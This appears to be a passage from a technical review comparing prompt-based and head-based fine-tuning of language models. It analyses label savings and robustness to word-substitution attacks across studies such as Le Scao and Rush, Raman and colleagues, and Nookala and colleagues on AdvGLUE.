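Le Scao and Rush do not explain why a prompt saves about 3,500 examples on MNLI but only 282 on RTE, even though the two tasks are so similar. Dataset size may be part of the reason. MNLI has nearly 400,000 training examples and RTE about 2,500, so a much larger gap is possible on the MNLI curves. CB has only 250, so a saving of 90 is more than a third of its training set. We can infer little from the MNLI figure about how much a prompt would help someone with 32 labels.

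### Meaningless answer words

A prompt might save examples because the model has already learned what its answer words mean. To test this, Le Scao and Rush took the six tasks whose answers fit in a single blank and replaced words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names, keeping the templates unchanged. Before fine-tuning, such a model classifies no better than one with a new head, because nothing connects a first name to a class.

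| Task | Saved by meaningful words over first names | Saved by first names over a head |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 150 ± 252 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ | 299 ± 81 | 453 ± 90 |
| MultiRC | 74 ± 56 | 309 ± 320 |
| RTE | 404 ± 68 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB | 78 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC | −354 ± 166 | −70 ± 160 |

Apart from rounding, the two columns add up to the prompt's total saving over the head, so dividing each by that total gives roughly its share. Meaningful words account for about 4% of the saving on MNLI, 40% on BoolQ and 87% on CB. On RTE, the prompt with first names did worse than the head, but the meaningful words more than made up for it.

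This fits a simple explanation. With only a handful of examples, the meaning of the label words matters a great deal, because a model given first names as labels has to learn from those examples which name stands for which class. This is easy to learn, and the model generally catches up with more data. On MNLI, the extra examples needed are too few to distinguish from noise. CB is so small that the extra examples needed there make up most of what a prompt could save.

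On large samples, most of the prompt's advantage comes from something other than the words' meaning. The source could be the template, or the use of a pretrained output layer instead of a random one. The control can't separate these because the version with first names keeps both. It also tests only clean accuracy, and the words' meaning could matter more or less under attack.

The wording of the template made little difference. Le Scao and Rush tried two or three quite different templates from PET on each task, and one template consistently beat the others only on small samples of BoolQ and WiC.

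### How firm are the numbers?

Each curve shows the highest accuracy that any run has reached at that sample size or a smaller one. If four runs on 32 examples score 52, 58, 61 and 74%, the curve shows 74%, although the average is about 61%. If every run on the next larger sample scores below 74%, the curve stays at 74%. Le Scao and Rush report that plotting the maximum mostly reduces noise and has little effect on the data advantage. Still, someone who trains a single model should expect accuracy closer to the average, and picking the best of four runs takes labelled validation examples, which also cost money.

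The choice also affects the uncertainties. Le Scao and Rush calculated these by leaving out one head run and one prompt run at a time, in all 16 combinations, and taking the standard deviation of the results. But if the curve keeps only the best run at each size, leaving out any of the other three doesn't change it. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the table shows, and I would not take the ± 2 on CB literally.

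The average also depends on the accuracy scale, since it gives a gain from 60% to 61% the same weight as one from 98% to 99%. Suppose a prompt saves 200 examples at 90% accuracy and 2,000 at 99%, with the saving rising linearly in between. The average saving is 1,100 on the ordinary scale and about 1,400 on the logit scale, which stretches the upper end. The choice of scale affects the size of the prompt's advantage more than its direction. When Le Scao and Rush gave more weight to gains near the top of the curve, the advantage grew on MNLI and CB and shrank on BoolQ and COPA.

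### The same calculation on other models

In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) repeated the calculation on five of the tasks with three more models. Two of them, T5-Large and BART-Large, are pretrained on ordinary text. The third, HTLM, starts from BART-Large and is trained further on 23 terabytes of simplified web pages that keep part of their HTML markup. Its prompts use the PET templates wrapped in HTML tags.

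| Task | RoBERTa-large | T5-Large | BART-Large | HTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 5,010 ± 230 | 4,020 ± 220 | 6,025 ± 440 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 650 ± 85 | 450 ± 55 | 855 ± 205 |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 300 ± 65 | 305 ± 25 | 840 ± 45 |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 150 ± 8 | 125 ± 10 | 255 ± 35 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −220 ± 20 | −110 ± 45 | 45 ± 25 |

The T5 and BART columns best support the original result. Prompts save examples on the same four tasks, in similar amounts, but require more examples on WiC. HTLM has the largest savings throughout and is the only model for which a prompt helps on WiC, though only slightly.

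The HTLM column needs more caution. HTLM's saving on RTE is nearly triple RoBERTa's (840 examples against 282), although Aghajanyan and colleagues describe it as double. Its average saving of 255 examples on CB can't come from the observed curves alone, because the CB training set has only 250 examples. Meaningful words also saved 255 examples over first names on CB, as many as the full prompt saved over the head. This suggests that HTLM's advantage on CB came from the words, but Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute all of it to the template.

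Each column also compares a prompt with the same model's own head. A large saving can come from a good prompt or a poor head, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

### Later comparisons

Later studies also measured savings in labels, but they compared different choices. *How Many Data Samples is an Additional Instruction Worth?* (Puri, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gave models an alternative wording of the task instructions they already had, and found that the extra instruction was worth about 200 examples on average. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* found that the number of labels a small tuned model needs to match a large untuned one depends heavily on the dataset, and that fine-tuning needs significantly more labels on two-class tasks.

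Large models have since made it possible to start with no labels. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) replaced the predictors from 24 published papers with prompted models. A prompt alone was enough on about a quarter of the test sets. On the rest, 500 labels closed most of the gap without changing the model's weights, and fine-tuning an open model on the same labels closed almost all of it. Prompts usually fell short because the label's name left out a convention the annotators had followed. The word "offensive", for example, gives a model a rough idea of what to look for, but not which borderline cases a particular group of annotators counted as offensive.

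Direct comparisons of heads and prompts from 2025 and 2026 mostly use full training sets, where the difference is small. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) compares the two on ModernBERT, a modernised BERT with 395 million parameters. Across seven datasets, the version that fills in a blank averaged 84.67% and the version with a head 84.39%. The blank-filling version had also been trained on 20 million instruction examples beforehand, so its small lead may not come from the prompt.

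Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, found no significant difference on two sets of patents between models with a classification head and models that write out the label. The format of the answer mattered far more than the templates had for Le Scao and Rush. On the patents that could have several labels, a seven-billion-parameter model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.26 when it answered in single letters and 0.84 when it answered with a structured list. Many of the letter answers counted as wrong because they failed an automatic format check, a problem that doesn't arise when the model fills a single blank from a fixed set of words.

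A head can even be more accurate than a prompt. *Punching Above Their Weight* (Sood and Savelka, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions, with either a head that scores each option separately or a prompt that asks for the letter of the right option. With 0.6 billion parameters, the head led by 2 to 3 points on four of five datasets. Its lead was mostly smaller at 1.7 billion, and there was no significant difference at 4 or 8 billion. Those four datasets have between about 12,000 and 40,000 training examples, enough to make the disadvantage of training a new layer from random values negligible. The fifth, ARC-Challenge, has only 1,119, and the head had no advantage there at any model size.

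These results neither rule out nor confirm large savings on small samples, since two accuracy curves can be far apart at small training-set sizes and still meet at the largest. Clavié and colleagues leave few-shot fine-tuning to future work.

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, did plot learning curves, from 128 examples to full datasets, but trained every model from scratch. Among their largest models, those that classified by filling in a blank beat those with a classification head when data were plentiful. On small samples, the best results came from models that generate text word by word or by gradually removing noise. This roughly fits Gao and colleagues' argument that the advantage of prompts on small samples comes from pretraining, although the blank-filling models also had a different training objective.

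The data-advantage calculation also works with robust accuracy on the vertical axis. The width of the gap would then be the number of labels a prompt saves in reaching a given accuracy under attack. Le Scao and Rush asked whether prompted models react differently to adversarial examples, but they did not measure this saving.

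## Do prompt-tuned models become robust with fewer examples?

Raman and colleagues trained prompt-tuned and head-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base on samples of increasing size and plotted learning curves for their accuracy on attacked text. They concluded that prompt-tuned models need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy, with or without an attack, and are also more robust at the same clean accuracy. The evidence for that extra robustness comes from models that had already learned their task, and on one of the two datasets the head-tuned model needed more than 200 examples to do so.

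### The training samples

One dataset is AG News, in which a model sorts news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from article titles and descriptions, with 30,000 training items per topic. Raman and colleagues' random samples therefore contain 60, 120, 300, 600, 1,200, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 items.

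The smallest sample, 60 items, is close in size to Gao and colleagues' K = 16, but it may not be balanced across topics. A random draw could easily contain 9 items on one topic and 21 on another.

The other dataset is BoolQ, which Le Scao and Rush also used. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs yes-or-no questions from Google searches with Wikipedia passages. The training set has about 9,400 questions, so fractions from 0.05% to 10% would give samples of roughly 5 to 940. The published curve runs from 100 to 4,000 questions, or about 1% to 43% of the set, so the stated fractions seem to describe only AG News.

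The four templates for AG News include "The category of this news is ____", with "politics", "sports", "business" and "technology" as answer words. The BoolQ templates include "The answer is ____", with "true" and "false" as answer words.

### What the learning curves show

Raman and colleagues published these curves as plots, without a table of values. Their public code includes trained BoolQ models but no results for the different training sizes. The discussion below relies on their descriptions of the curves.

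With 60 AG News items, the head-tuned model hardly learns the task, while the prompt-tuned model performs "exceedingly well". The prompt-tuned model's clean accuracy stays considerably higher up to about 200 items. On BoolQ, the head-tuned model is no better than a random classifier at 200 questions, and the prompt-tuned model does much better with fewer. Le Scao and Rush's result for BoolQ points in the same direction.

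Under attack, prompt-tuned models are consistently more accurate than head-tuned models when the training sample is small. The most striking result is on AG News, where a prompt-tuned model trained on 5% of the data (6,000 items) is about as robust as a head-tuned model trained on all 120,000. The data advantage, as defined in the previous section, is about 114,000 labels at that level of robust accuracy.

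A figure that large can come from a modest difference between two models. Suppose the head's robust accuracy were 41% with 12,000 items and 43% with 120,000. A prompt-tuned model that reached 43% with 12,000 items would appear to save 108,000 labels, although it led by only two points at that size. The number of labels saved is a poor measure of the difference between the models if the head's accuracy barely rises with more data. The experiment can't show whether this is the case, because it tested no sizes between 12,000 and the full dataset.

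Raman and colleagues also write that the relative benefit of the prompt peaks at around 5 to 10% of the data, which suggests that the head's curve isn't flat. If they mean the gap in percentage points, the gap at 6,000 items should be at least as large as on the full dataset, where it is 8.6 points under TextFooler and 6.9 under TextBugger. Since the prompt-tuned model at 6,000 items roughly equals the fully trained head, the head at 6,000 items would have to be at least 7 to 9 points below its own final level. The saving would then reflect a real difference in how quickly the two methods become robust. This inference depends on the meaning of "relative benefit", which could also be a ratio.

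The prompt improves clean accuracy most on the smallest samples. If the peak is where Raman and colleagues place it, however, the prompt improves robust accuracy most with 6,000 to 12,000 labels, so anyone with only a few dozen would miss the largest gain. This makes sense, because a model has to classify a text correctly before it can resist an attack on it. The peak could be at an even larger sample size, as 12,000 is the largest partial sample they tried.

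The prompt-tuned model also keeps improving with more data. Its robust accuracy under TextFooler is 51.5% when trained on the full dataset, about 8.6 points higher than with 6,000 items, if the curves use that attack. The full dataset is about twenty times larger, so the gain is about two points per doubling.

### Points near chance

The BoolQ results at 100 and 200 questions need care because "no better than random" could mean two things. A coin flip gets 50% right, while a model that always answers "yes" would get about 62%, since Clark and colleagues report that 62.31% of the training answers are "yes". A random sample of 200 questions contains about 125 with the answer "yes", so a model that has learned nothing else may well learn to always answer "yes".

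Such a model would also have a robust accuracy of about 62%, since its answer never changes. Raman and colleagues' best BoolQ model, trained on all the data with an added defence, reaches 52.2% under TextFooler. The head's robust accuracy on the smallest BoolQ samples therefore can't show whether it is robust.

The comparison at equal clean accuracy does not seem to include these points. The axis labels of the BoolQ robustness curve run from 70 to 80% for clean accuracy and from 20 to 40% for robust accuracy, so a model at 62% on both would lie well outside the plot. On AG News, where guessing gives 25%, the labels for clean accuracy start at 82%. Leaving out collapsed models is right, but it means the curves cannot show effective robustness at training sizes where the head fails.

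### Robustness at equal clean accuracy

Raman and colleagues also plotted robust accuracy against clean accuracy for models trained on different numbers of examples. On BoolQ, the prompt-tuned curve lies above the head-tuned one. On AG News, they describe the prompt-tuned curve as "much steeper". The slope does not measure effective robustness, but they also report that the prompt-tuned models are more robust at equal clean accuracy, which is evidence of it.

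The curves have few points. The BoolQ experiment has seven training sizes, but the head-tuned baseline is no better than chance at 200 questions, which leaves at most five sizes for that baseline: 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000. Raman and colleagues average over three random seeds in their main tables but do not state how many runs they used for each point on the curves.

They don't name the attack used for the curves either. On BoolQ, robust accuracies between 20 and 40% are consistent with TextFooler. The axis labels for AG News go up to 60%, at clean accuracies of about 90%, but the fully trained prompt-tuned model reaches only 51.5% under TextFooler, with a clean accuracy of 94.3%. The AG News curve may use TextBugger, under which the same model reaches 68.7%, or the axis may simply extend past the highest point. This uncertainty doesn't affect which method is ahead, but it makes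 comparing the heights of the two datasets' curves unsafe.

### Results with all the training data

The results for models trained on full datasets are firmer evidence because Raman and colleagues published the values. With enough data, the two methods usually classify unaltered text about equally well, so these results also come close to a comparison at equal clean accuracy without requiring a curve. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds on 1,000 test items. The last column is calculated from the published values.

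| Model and task | Clean, head | Clean, prompt | TextFooler, head | TextFooler, prompt | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, film reviews (SST-2) | 93.6 | 93.9 | 40.2 | 46.9 | 6.7 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 94.5 | 94.3 | 42.9 | 51.5 | 8.6 |
| RoBERTa, BoolQ | 80.6 | 82.0 | 28.2 | 42.9 | 14.7 |
| RoBERTa, 14 topics (DBPedia) | 97.3 | 97.0 | 43.8 | 57.2 | 13.4 |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases (MRPC) | 87.9 | 88.4 | 41.5 | 44.8 | 3.3 |
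| BERT, film reviews | 91.9 | 91.7 | 38.3 | 44.6 | 6.3 |
| BERT, AG News | 93.7 | 93.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 | 8.8 |
| BERT, BoolQ | 71.1 | 71.4 | 21.8 | 31.1 | 9.3 |
| GPT-2, AG News | 93.7 | 93.8 | 27.6 | 31.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 61.0 | 72.5 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 8.5 |

The prompt-tuned model is more robust in every row, including three where its clean accuracy is slightly lower. The clean accuracies differ by no more than 1.4 points in every row except the last.

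RoBERTa on BoolQ has the largest gap in robust accuracy, with the prompt-tuned model 14.7 points ahead of the head-tuned one under attack. Its lead in clean accuracy is also the largest in the first nine rows, at 1.4 points. For that lead to explain the whole gap, robust accuracy would have to rise by more than ten points for every point of clean accuracy. The head-tuned models give a rough estimate of the usual rate. From BERT to RoBERTa, clean accuracy on BoolQ rises by 9.5 points and robust accuracy by 6.4, or about 0.7 points per point. At that rate, the prompt-tuned RoBERTa should reach about 29% under TextFooler, and it exceeds this by almost 14 points. Two different pretrained models make a poor baseline, but the true rate would have to be many times higher for clean accuracy to explain the gap.

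For BERT on BoolQ, the robust accuracies are easier to compare because the clean accuracies are only 0.3 points apart. The robust accuracies differ by 9.3 points, but the head's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds, so the size of this gap is less certain than that of RoBERTa's.

Across the film reviews, AG News and BoolQ, the prompt raises RoBERTa's robust accuracy under all four attacks, by about 8 points on average. The gains range from 4.4 points for film reviews under TextBugger to 14.7 points for BoolQ under TextFooler. One value is uncertain because the published paper gives the prompt-tuned model's accuracy on BoolQ under TextBugger as 46.8% in one table and 49.8% in another.

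Raman and colleagues limited BertAttack to 100 queries per item and the misspelling attack to 300 because both are slow. These limits probably weakened the attacks. BoolQ passages average 108 tokens, so a search that tests the importance of each word separately could use up 100 queries before it replaces anything. Consistent with this, robust accuracy under BertAttack (48.1% for the head and 61.5% for the prompt) is much higher than under TextFooler. An attacker who could make more queries would probably do more damage to both models.

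On BoolQ, the prompt alone improved robustness more than the standard defence, adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs shifted in whatever direction increases its error. Raman and colleagues shifted the numerical representations of the words by a single step during training. This raised the head's accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2% to 39.0%, while the best of three published defences reached 38.0%. The prompt reached 42.9% without adversarial training and 52.2% with it. Training with the prompt took about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with five to ten times as much for earlier defences.

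### GPT-2

GPT-2 generates text from left to right, so the blank has to come last and every template follows the input text. On AG News, the two GPT-2 classifiers have almost the same clean accuracy, and the prompt adds 3.8 points of accuracy under TextFooler. This gain is less than half of BERT's on the same dataset and close to the margin of error on 1,000 test items.

On BoolQ, the gap in robust accuracy is larger, at 8.5 points, but it supports no conclusion about effective robustness because the prompt-tuned model's clean accuracy is also 11.5 points higher. Clean accuracy would explain the whole gap if robust accuracy rose by 0.74 points for each point of clean accuracy, which is close to the rough rate of 0.7 between BERT and RoBERTa.

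That rate can't safely be applied to GPT-2 on BoolQ, however, because pretrained models with the same clean accuracy can differ in robustness. On AG News, head-tuned BERT and GPT-2 both have a clean accuracy of 93.7%, but under TextFooler BERT's accuracy is 37.5% and GPT-2's is 27.6%. GPT-2 would need its own robustness curve on BoolQ, with prompt-tuned and head-tuned models trained on samples of several sizes, and Raman and colleagues did not report one.

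After training on all of BoolQ, the head-tuned GPT-2 scored 61.0%, slightly less than it would have scored by always answering "yes". The attack lowered its accuracy to 20.2%, which would have been impossible if the model had given every question the same answer. The prompt-tuned model, trained on the same questions, learned at least part of the task.

### How fair is the comparison on small samples?

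The full-data results are strong evidence that the prompt-tuned models in this experiment resist these attacks better. The comparison at 60 or 200 examples is less certain, because several features of the set-up may put the head at a disadvantage with so little data.

One difference between the models is the amount of training. Raman and colleagues used the same learning rate and a maximum of 20 passes through the data for every model, but they updated the head-tuned model after every 32 examples and the prompt-tuned model after every 8. With 60 examples, the head-tuned model therefore gets 2 updates per pass and at most 40 in total, while the prompt-tuned model gets 8 per pass and up to 160. Training also stops early if validation accuracy doesn't improve for ten passes, so a head-tuned model that is slow to improve could get only about 20 updates.

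This is very little training for a head with nearly 600,000 random weights. Some of its failure at 60 examples may come from stopping too soon rather than from having too few labels. Giving both models the same number of updates would test this, but Raman and colleagues do not report such a test. The problem largely disappears with 6,000 examples, because the head-tuned model then gets up to 3,760 updates.

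Raman and colleagues also did not adjust the settings for each training size, as Liu and colleagues did, or tune them to a published baseline for the head, as Le Scao and Rush did. Le Scao and Rush's tuning makes the savings in examples they report for clean accuracy more trustworthy than the low end of Raman and colleagues' curves, even though both studies' results point in the same direction.

The training-set sizes also leave out the labels used for validation. Raman and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its validation accuracy, and for datasets without a public validation set, they set aside 10% of the training data. AG News has only training and test items, so this could mean 12,000 validation items, 200 times as many as the smallest training sample. A model "trained on 60 examples" would then have used 12,060 labels. In the comparison at 5%, the prompt-tuned model would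 need 18,000 labels in total and the model with a classification head 120,000, which is 6.7 times fewer instead of 20.

They may instead have set aside 10% of each sample for validation. With 60 items, that would be only six, and the choice between versions of the model would be close to random. Either way, someone with just 60 labels can't expect to match the published result. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the training and validation sets to be the same size.

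The methods differ in more than the output layer, because the prompt-tuned model averages predictions from four templates while the head-tuned model makes a single prediction. Averaging usually makes predictions steadier, which may help most when training data are scarce, but prediction takes about 1.5 times as long as with the head. With a single template and all the training data, about half of the 14.7-point gain on BoolQ remains. Raman and colleagues did not test a single template or an average of four heads on small samples, so it is unknown how much of the few-shot advantage comes from averaging.

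Finally, Raman and colleagues drew their curves for only two datasets, and the gains on full data vary by a factor of more than four across RoBERTa's five tasks. On paraphrases, the gain under TextFooler was only 3.3 points. If they had plotted that task instead of BoolQ, the two methods might have been hard to tell apart.

### Do the attacks change the right answer?

Raman and colleagues tested graduate students in machine learning on BoolQ to find out how often an attack changes the correct answer. They used passages that TextFooler had altered in ways that made an adversarially trained, prompt-tuned model change its answer. The questions were not altered. The students saw 250 items, 167 with the altered passage and 83 with the original. They had to answer each question from the passage alone, rate their confidence, and judge whether someone had tampered with the text.

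| | Original passages | Altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 74% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 75% |
| Judged to be altered | 6% | 29% |
| Unsure whether altered | 12% | 17% |

Students answered correctly less often when the passage had been attacked, but they still did far better than the model, which by construction got all of those passages wrong. This suggests that most of TextFooler's successful attacks cause real model errors.

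The 11-point fall is a rough estimate. With 167 and 83 items, its margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the attacks may have changed very few correct answers or about a fifth of them. The labels are also imperfect without any attack. When Clark and colleagues rechecked 110 BoolQ questions, they disagreed with the original annotator on 11, six of which were debatable. The students' 15% error rate on untouched passages probably includes some such cases, so the difference between the two columns is more informative than the 74% alone.

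Raman and colleagues also give a higher figure of 47% for altered passages that were either easy to detect or no longer had their original label. This overstates the share of invalid attacks. Students judged 6% of the original passages to be altered and answered 15% of them wrongly, so between 15 and 21% of unaltered passages would also count as invalid by this standard. And if a passage contains an odd synonym but still makes the right answer clear, a model that answers wrongly has made an error.

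The effect on robust accuracy depends on the share of successful attacks that are invalid. Call this share v, and let C be clean accuracy and R measured robust accuracy. The attack succeeds on C − R of the test items. If a model deserves credit for the invalid ones, its corrected robust accuracy is

R′ = R + v × (C − R)

With v = 0.11, the head-tuned RoBERTa on BoolQ rises from 28.2% to 34.0%, and the prompt-tuned one from 42.9% to 47.2%. Raman and colleagues infer from the study that their method is more robust than the measured figures suggest. That is right, but it applies to the head as well, and the head gains more because it has more failures to correct. The gap between the methods shrinks from 14.7 points to 13.2. Even with v = 0.47, about 8 points would remain. As long as both methods have the same v, the gap after correction is

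(1 − v) × (gap in R) + v × (gap in C)

so invalid attacks can narrow the prompt's lead but cannot reverse it while the prompt-tuned model is also at least as accurate on clean text.

The share of successful attacks that are invalid may well differ between the methods. An attacker probably has to change more words to flip a more robust model's answer, and each extra change makes it more likely that the passage has lost its original meaning. If 11% of the successful attacks on the prompt-tuned model are invalid but fewer than about 8% of those on the head-tuned model are, the correction widens the prompt-tuned model's lead. The students saw only passages that had fooled the prompt-tuned model with adversarial training, the most robust of the BoolQ models. Measuring the effect on the comparison would also require passages that had fooled the head-tuned model.

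## Why did another few-shot study find prompting less robust?

Nookala and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion from Raman and colleagues. They report that plain prompt-based fine-tuning on a few examples is less robust than a classification head, whether the head trains on the same few examples or on the full dataset. But in their tables, the plain prompt method scored about the same on attacked text as a head trained on equally few examples, and a prompt method closer to MVP beat that head on all six tests. Most of the disagreement comes from how Nookala and colleagues measured robustness and which prompt method they treated as typical.

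### The experiment

The study fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge, a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters, on 64 labelled examples per class (K = 64). It then measured the model's accuracy on unaltered items from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on the matching items in AdvGLUE, the fixed adversarial test set.

Two of the six tests are SST-2, which uses film reviews, and RTE. Two more come from MNLI. The test items in MNLI-m ("matched") come from the same kinds of text as MNLI's training data, and those in MNLI-mm come from different kinds. In QQP the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

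Nookala and colleagues compared four few-shot methods:

- The few-shot head is ordinary head-based fine-tuning on the small sample.
- LM-BFF uses one template, such as "It was ____" after a film review, along with its usual solved examples. At test time it combines the predictions from different sets of them.
- PET here combines four models, one per template, without solved examples or unlabelled text.
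- iPET starts from two random samples, or folds, of 64 examples per class. A model trained on one fold labels new text for the model trained on the other, and the two repeat this over three generations. The training set should triple each time, but there were only 500 unlabelled texts. Tripling 128 film reviews twice would take 1,152 examples, and at most 628 were available.

They took their training settings from Gao and colleagues instead of tuning them for each method, and averaged their results over five runs. For comparison, they also trained a head on all the data. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, over the six tests. The points lost are calculated from the two accuracies.

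| Method | Labelled examples per class | Clean | AdvGLUE | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, full data | All | 91.7 | 59.3 | 32.4 | 35.3% |
| Few-shot head | 64 | 66.2 | 50.9 | 15.3 | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 64 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 30.1 | 36.9% |
| PET | 64 | 78.6 | 57.2 | 21.4 | 27.2% |
| iPET | Two folds of 64 | 80.8 | 58.1 | 22.7 | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues judge robustness by the relative drop. By that measure, LM-BFF is less robust than both heads, while PET and iPET are more robust than the head trained on all the data. They conclude that prompting alone harms robustness, but that unlabelled data or several templates can reverse the harm.

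### How the relative drop produces this ranking

LM-BFF and the few-shot head have almost the same accuracy on attacked items, at 51.3% and 50.9%. LM-BFF has the larger drop only because its accuracy on unaltered items is 15 points higher. Replacing the head with LM-BFF would therefore raise accuracy on ordinary text without, on average, lowering it under attack.

The head's smallest relative drop, 6.3%, is on RTE, where it scores 56.9% on unaltered items and 53.3% on altered ones. Wang and colleagues list 146 unaltered RTE items with one label and 131 with the other, so a classifier that always chose the more common label would score 52.7%. The head has barely learned this task, so its accuracy has very little room to fall.

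The comparison with the full-data head is fragile for a different reason. LM-BFF's relative drop is only 1.6 percentage points larger, and it loses fewer points than the full-data head, 30.1 against 32.4, so it would be slightly more robust if we counted points lost. Counting points is a common choice. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, does this on AdvGLUE++, a later version of the test set.

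Nookala and colleagues also write that LM-BFF has a larger relative drop than the full-data head on four of the six tests. Their accuracy figures show this on only three: SST-2, QQP and RTE.

The reported drops for the full-data head on individual tests also appear to be wrong. They match a calculation that combines ALBERT's adversarial accuracy with RoBERTa-large's clean accuracy, both as published by Wang and colleagues. On RTE, for example, the reported drop of 15.7% follows from RoBERTa-large's clean accuracy of 86.6%, while ALBERT's own 88.4% gives a drop of 17.4%. The errors are small and don't change which method wins on any test.

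### Which items did the models see?

AdvGLUE has a public development set and a larger test set, which was hidden when Nookala and colleagues did their work. Researchers had to submit a model to get a test score until AdvGLUE's maintainers released the test set on 25 January 2024. Nookala and colleagues mention a test set in one caption, but judging from the numbers, they seem to have used a mixture of the development and test sets.

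The row for the full-data head matches, after rounding, the results Wang and colleagues published for ALBERT-xxlarge on the hidden test set. Nookala and colleagues report no variation between runs for this row, so they probably copied those results.

The results for the few-shot head and LM-BFF probably come from the public set, because the reported averages fit its sizes. The public set has 148 film reviews, so five runs produce 740 answers, and the average accuracy must be a whole number of correct answers divided by 740. For example, 400 correct answers give 54.1%, but no whole number of correct answers gives 54.0%. Of the 31 adversarial averages that Nookala and colleagues report for these two methods, 30 are possible with the public set's sizes. Only about 20 would fit by chance if the averages were unrelated to those sizes.

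The same check raises a doubt about PET. Only one of its six averages could be the mean of five runs on the public set, but all six could be means of four. PET used four templates, so its row may show the average accuracy of four single-template models rather than the accuracy of their combined predictions. If so, PET's good results can't come from combining templates, which is the explanation Nookala and colleagues give. But six rounded numbers are weak evidence, and Nookala and colleagues say they evaluated the combined models.

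The table below gives adversarial accuracy on each test, with the number of public items that Wang and colleagues list. The third column is the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer. For MNLI, this score covers both parts together because their labels are published only in combined form. The last column is LM-BFF's 95% margin of error from the choice of test items. The third and last columns are calculated from published figures and assume the models were tested on the public items.

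| Test | Items | Most common answer | Few-shot head | LM-BFF | PET | iPET | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 61.7 | 65.9 | ± 8.0 |
| QQP | 78 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 46.2 | 59.3 | 59.6 | ± 11.1 |
| MNLI-m | 121 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 47.1 | 55.6 | 60.3 | ± 8.9 |
| MNLI-mm | 162 | 37.8 | 41.6 | 40.1 | 44.8 | 47.2 | ± 7.5 |
| RTE | 81 | 56.8 | 53.3 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.1 | ± 10.7 |
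| QNLI | 148 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 61.5 | 67.9 | 57.4 | ± 7.8 |
| Average | | 48.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 57.2 | 58.1 | ± 3.7 |

Averaging over five runs does little to shrink these margins of error, since every run uses the same test items. Most gaps on a single test are therefore too small to interpret. The averages across tests are more reliable, with PET leading LM-BFF by 5.9 points and iPET leading it by 6.8. The margin of error for such a gap would be about 5 points if the methods were tested on separate items, and is probably smaller because they were tested on the same ones.

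The few-shot head and LM-BFF both average only two or three points more than a classifier that always gives the most common answer, so the study provides little evidence about which method is more robust. Both may still have learned something useful, since many AdvGLUE items were selected because they fooled well-trained models. For example, BERT-large, trained on all the film reviews, scores 33.0% on the hidden AdvGLUE reviews, although always answering "positive" would score 58.5%.

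### More labelled examples

Nookala and colleagues also trained LM-BFF on samples of different sizes for SST-2 and MNLI-m. The relative drops in the table are calculated from their accuracies.

| K | SST-2 clean | SST-2 AdvGLUE | SST-2 drop | MNLI-m clean | MNLI-m AdvGLUE | MNLI-m drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.6 | 56.5 | 39% | 69.1 | 49.1 | 29% |
| 32 | 93.2 | 55.3 | 41% | 75.2 | 49.9 | 34% |
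| 64 | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42% | 76.7 | 47.1 | 39% |
| 128 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 38% | 80.8 | 51.7 | 36% |
| 256 | 94.7 | 63.1 | 33% | 83.2 | 53.6 | 36% |

They write that the drop shrinks slightly with more examples on both tasks. This is true for SST-2 if we compare the smallest and largest training sets. But on MNLI-m, the drop is larger at K = 256 than at K = 16.

The model did not become more fragile on MNLI-m, however. Its accuracy on attacked items rose by 4.5 points, and the ratio of attacked to unaltered accuracy got worse only because accuracy on unaltered items rose by 14.1. On SST-2, accuracy on unaltered reviews was already 92.6% with 32 labelled reviews and had little room to grow, so most of the later improvement was on attacked reviews.

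Even these changes may be partly noise. The decline on attacked film reviews between K = 16 and K = 64 amounts to three or four reviews out of 148. For MNLI-m, Nookala and colleagues report accuracy on attacked items twice for the same set-up (LM-BFF, ALBERT-xxlarge, K = 64), once as 47.1% and once, in a comparison of pretrained models, as 51.6%. This 4.5-point difference is as large as the whole gain from K = 16 to K = 256.

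Training may have repeated each example less often as the training set grew. LM-BFF trained for 1,000 updates with 8 examples per update. If Nookala and colleagues used these settings at every K, the model saw each film review about 250 times at K = 16 and about 16 times at K = 256. Some of the gain on attacked reviews could then come from less repetition rather than from the extra labels.

Taken at face value, the SST-2 results fit the pattern Raman and colleagues described, in which prompting improves clean accuracy before it improves robust accuracy. With 32 labelled reviews, LM-BFF already reaches most of its best clean accuracy, but its accuracy on attacked reviews does not improve until K = 128.

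### PET and iPET at equal clean accuracy

The sweep also allows effective robustness to replace the relative drop. The baseline curve for each task is a linear interpolation between LM-BFF's five points.

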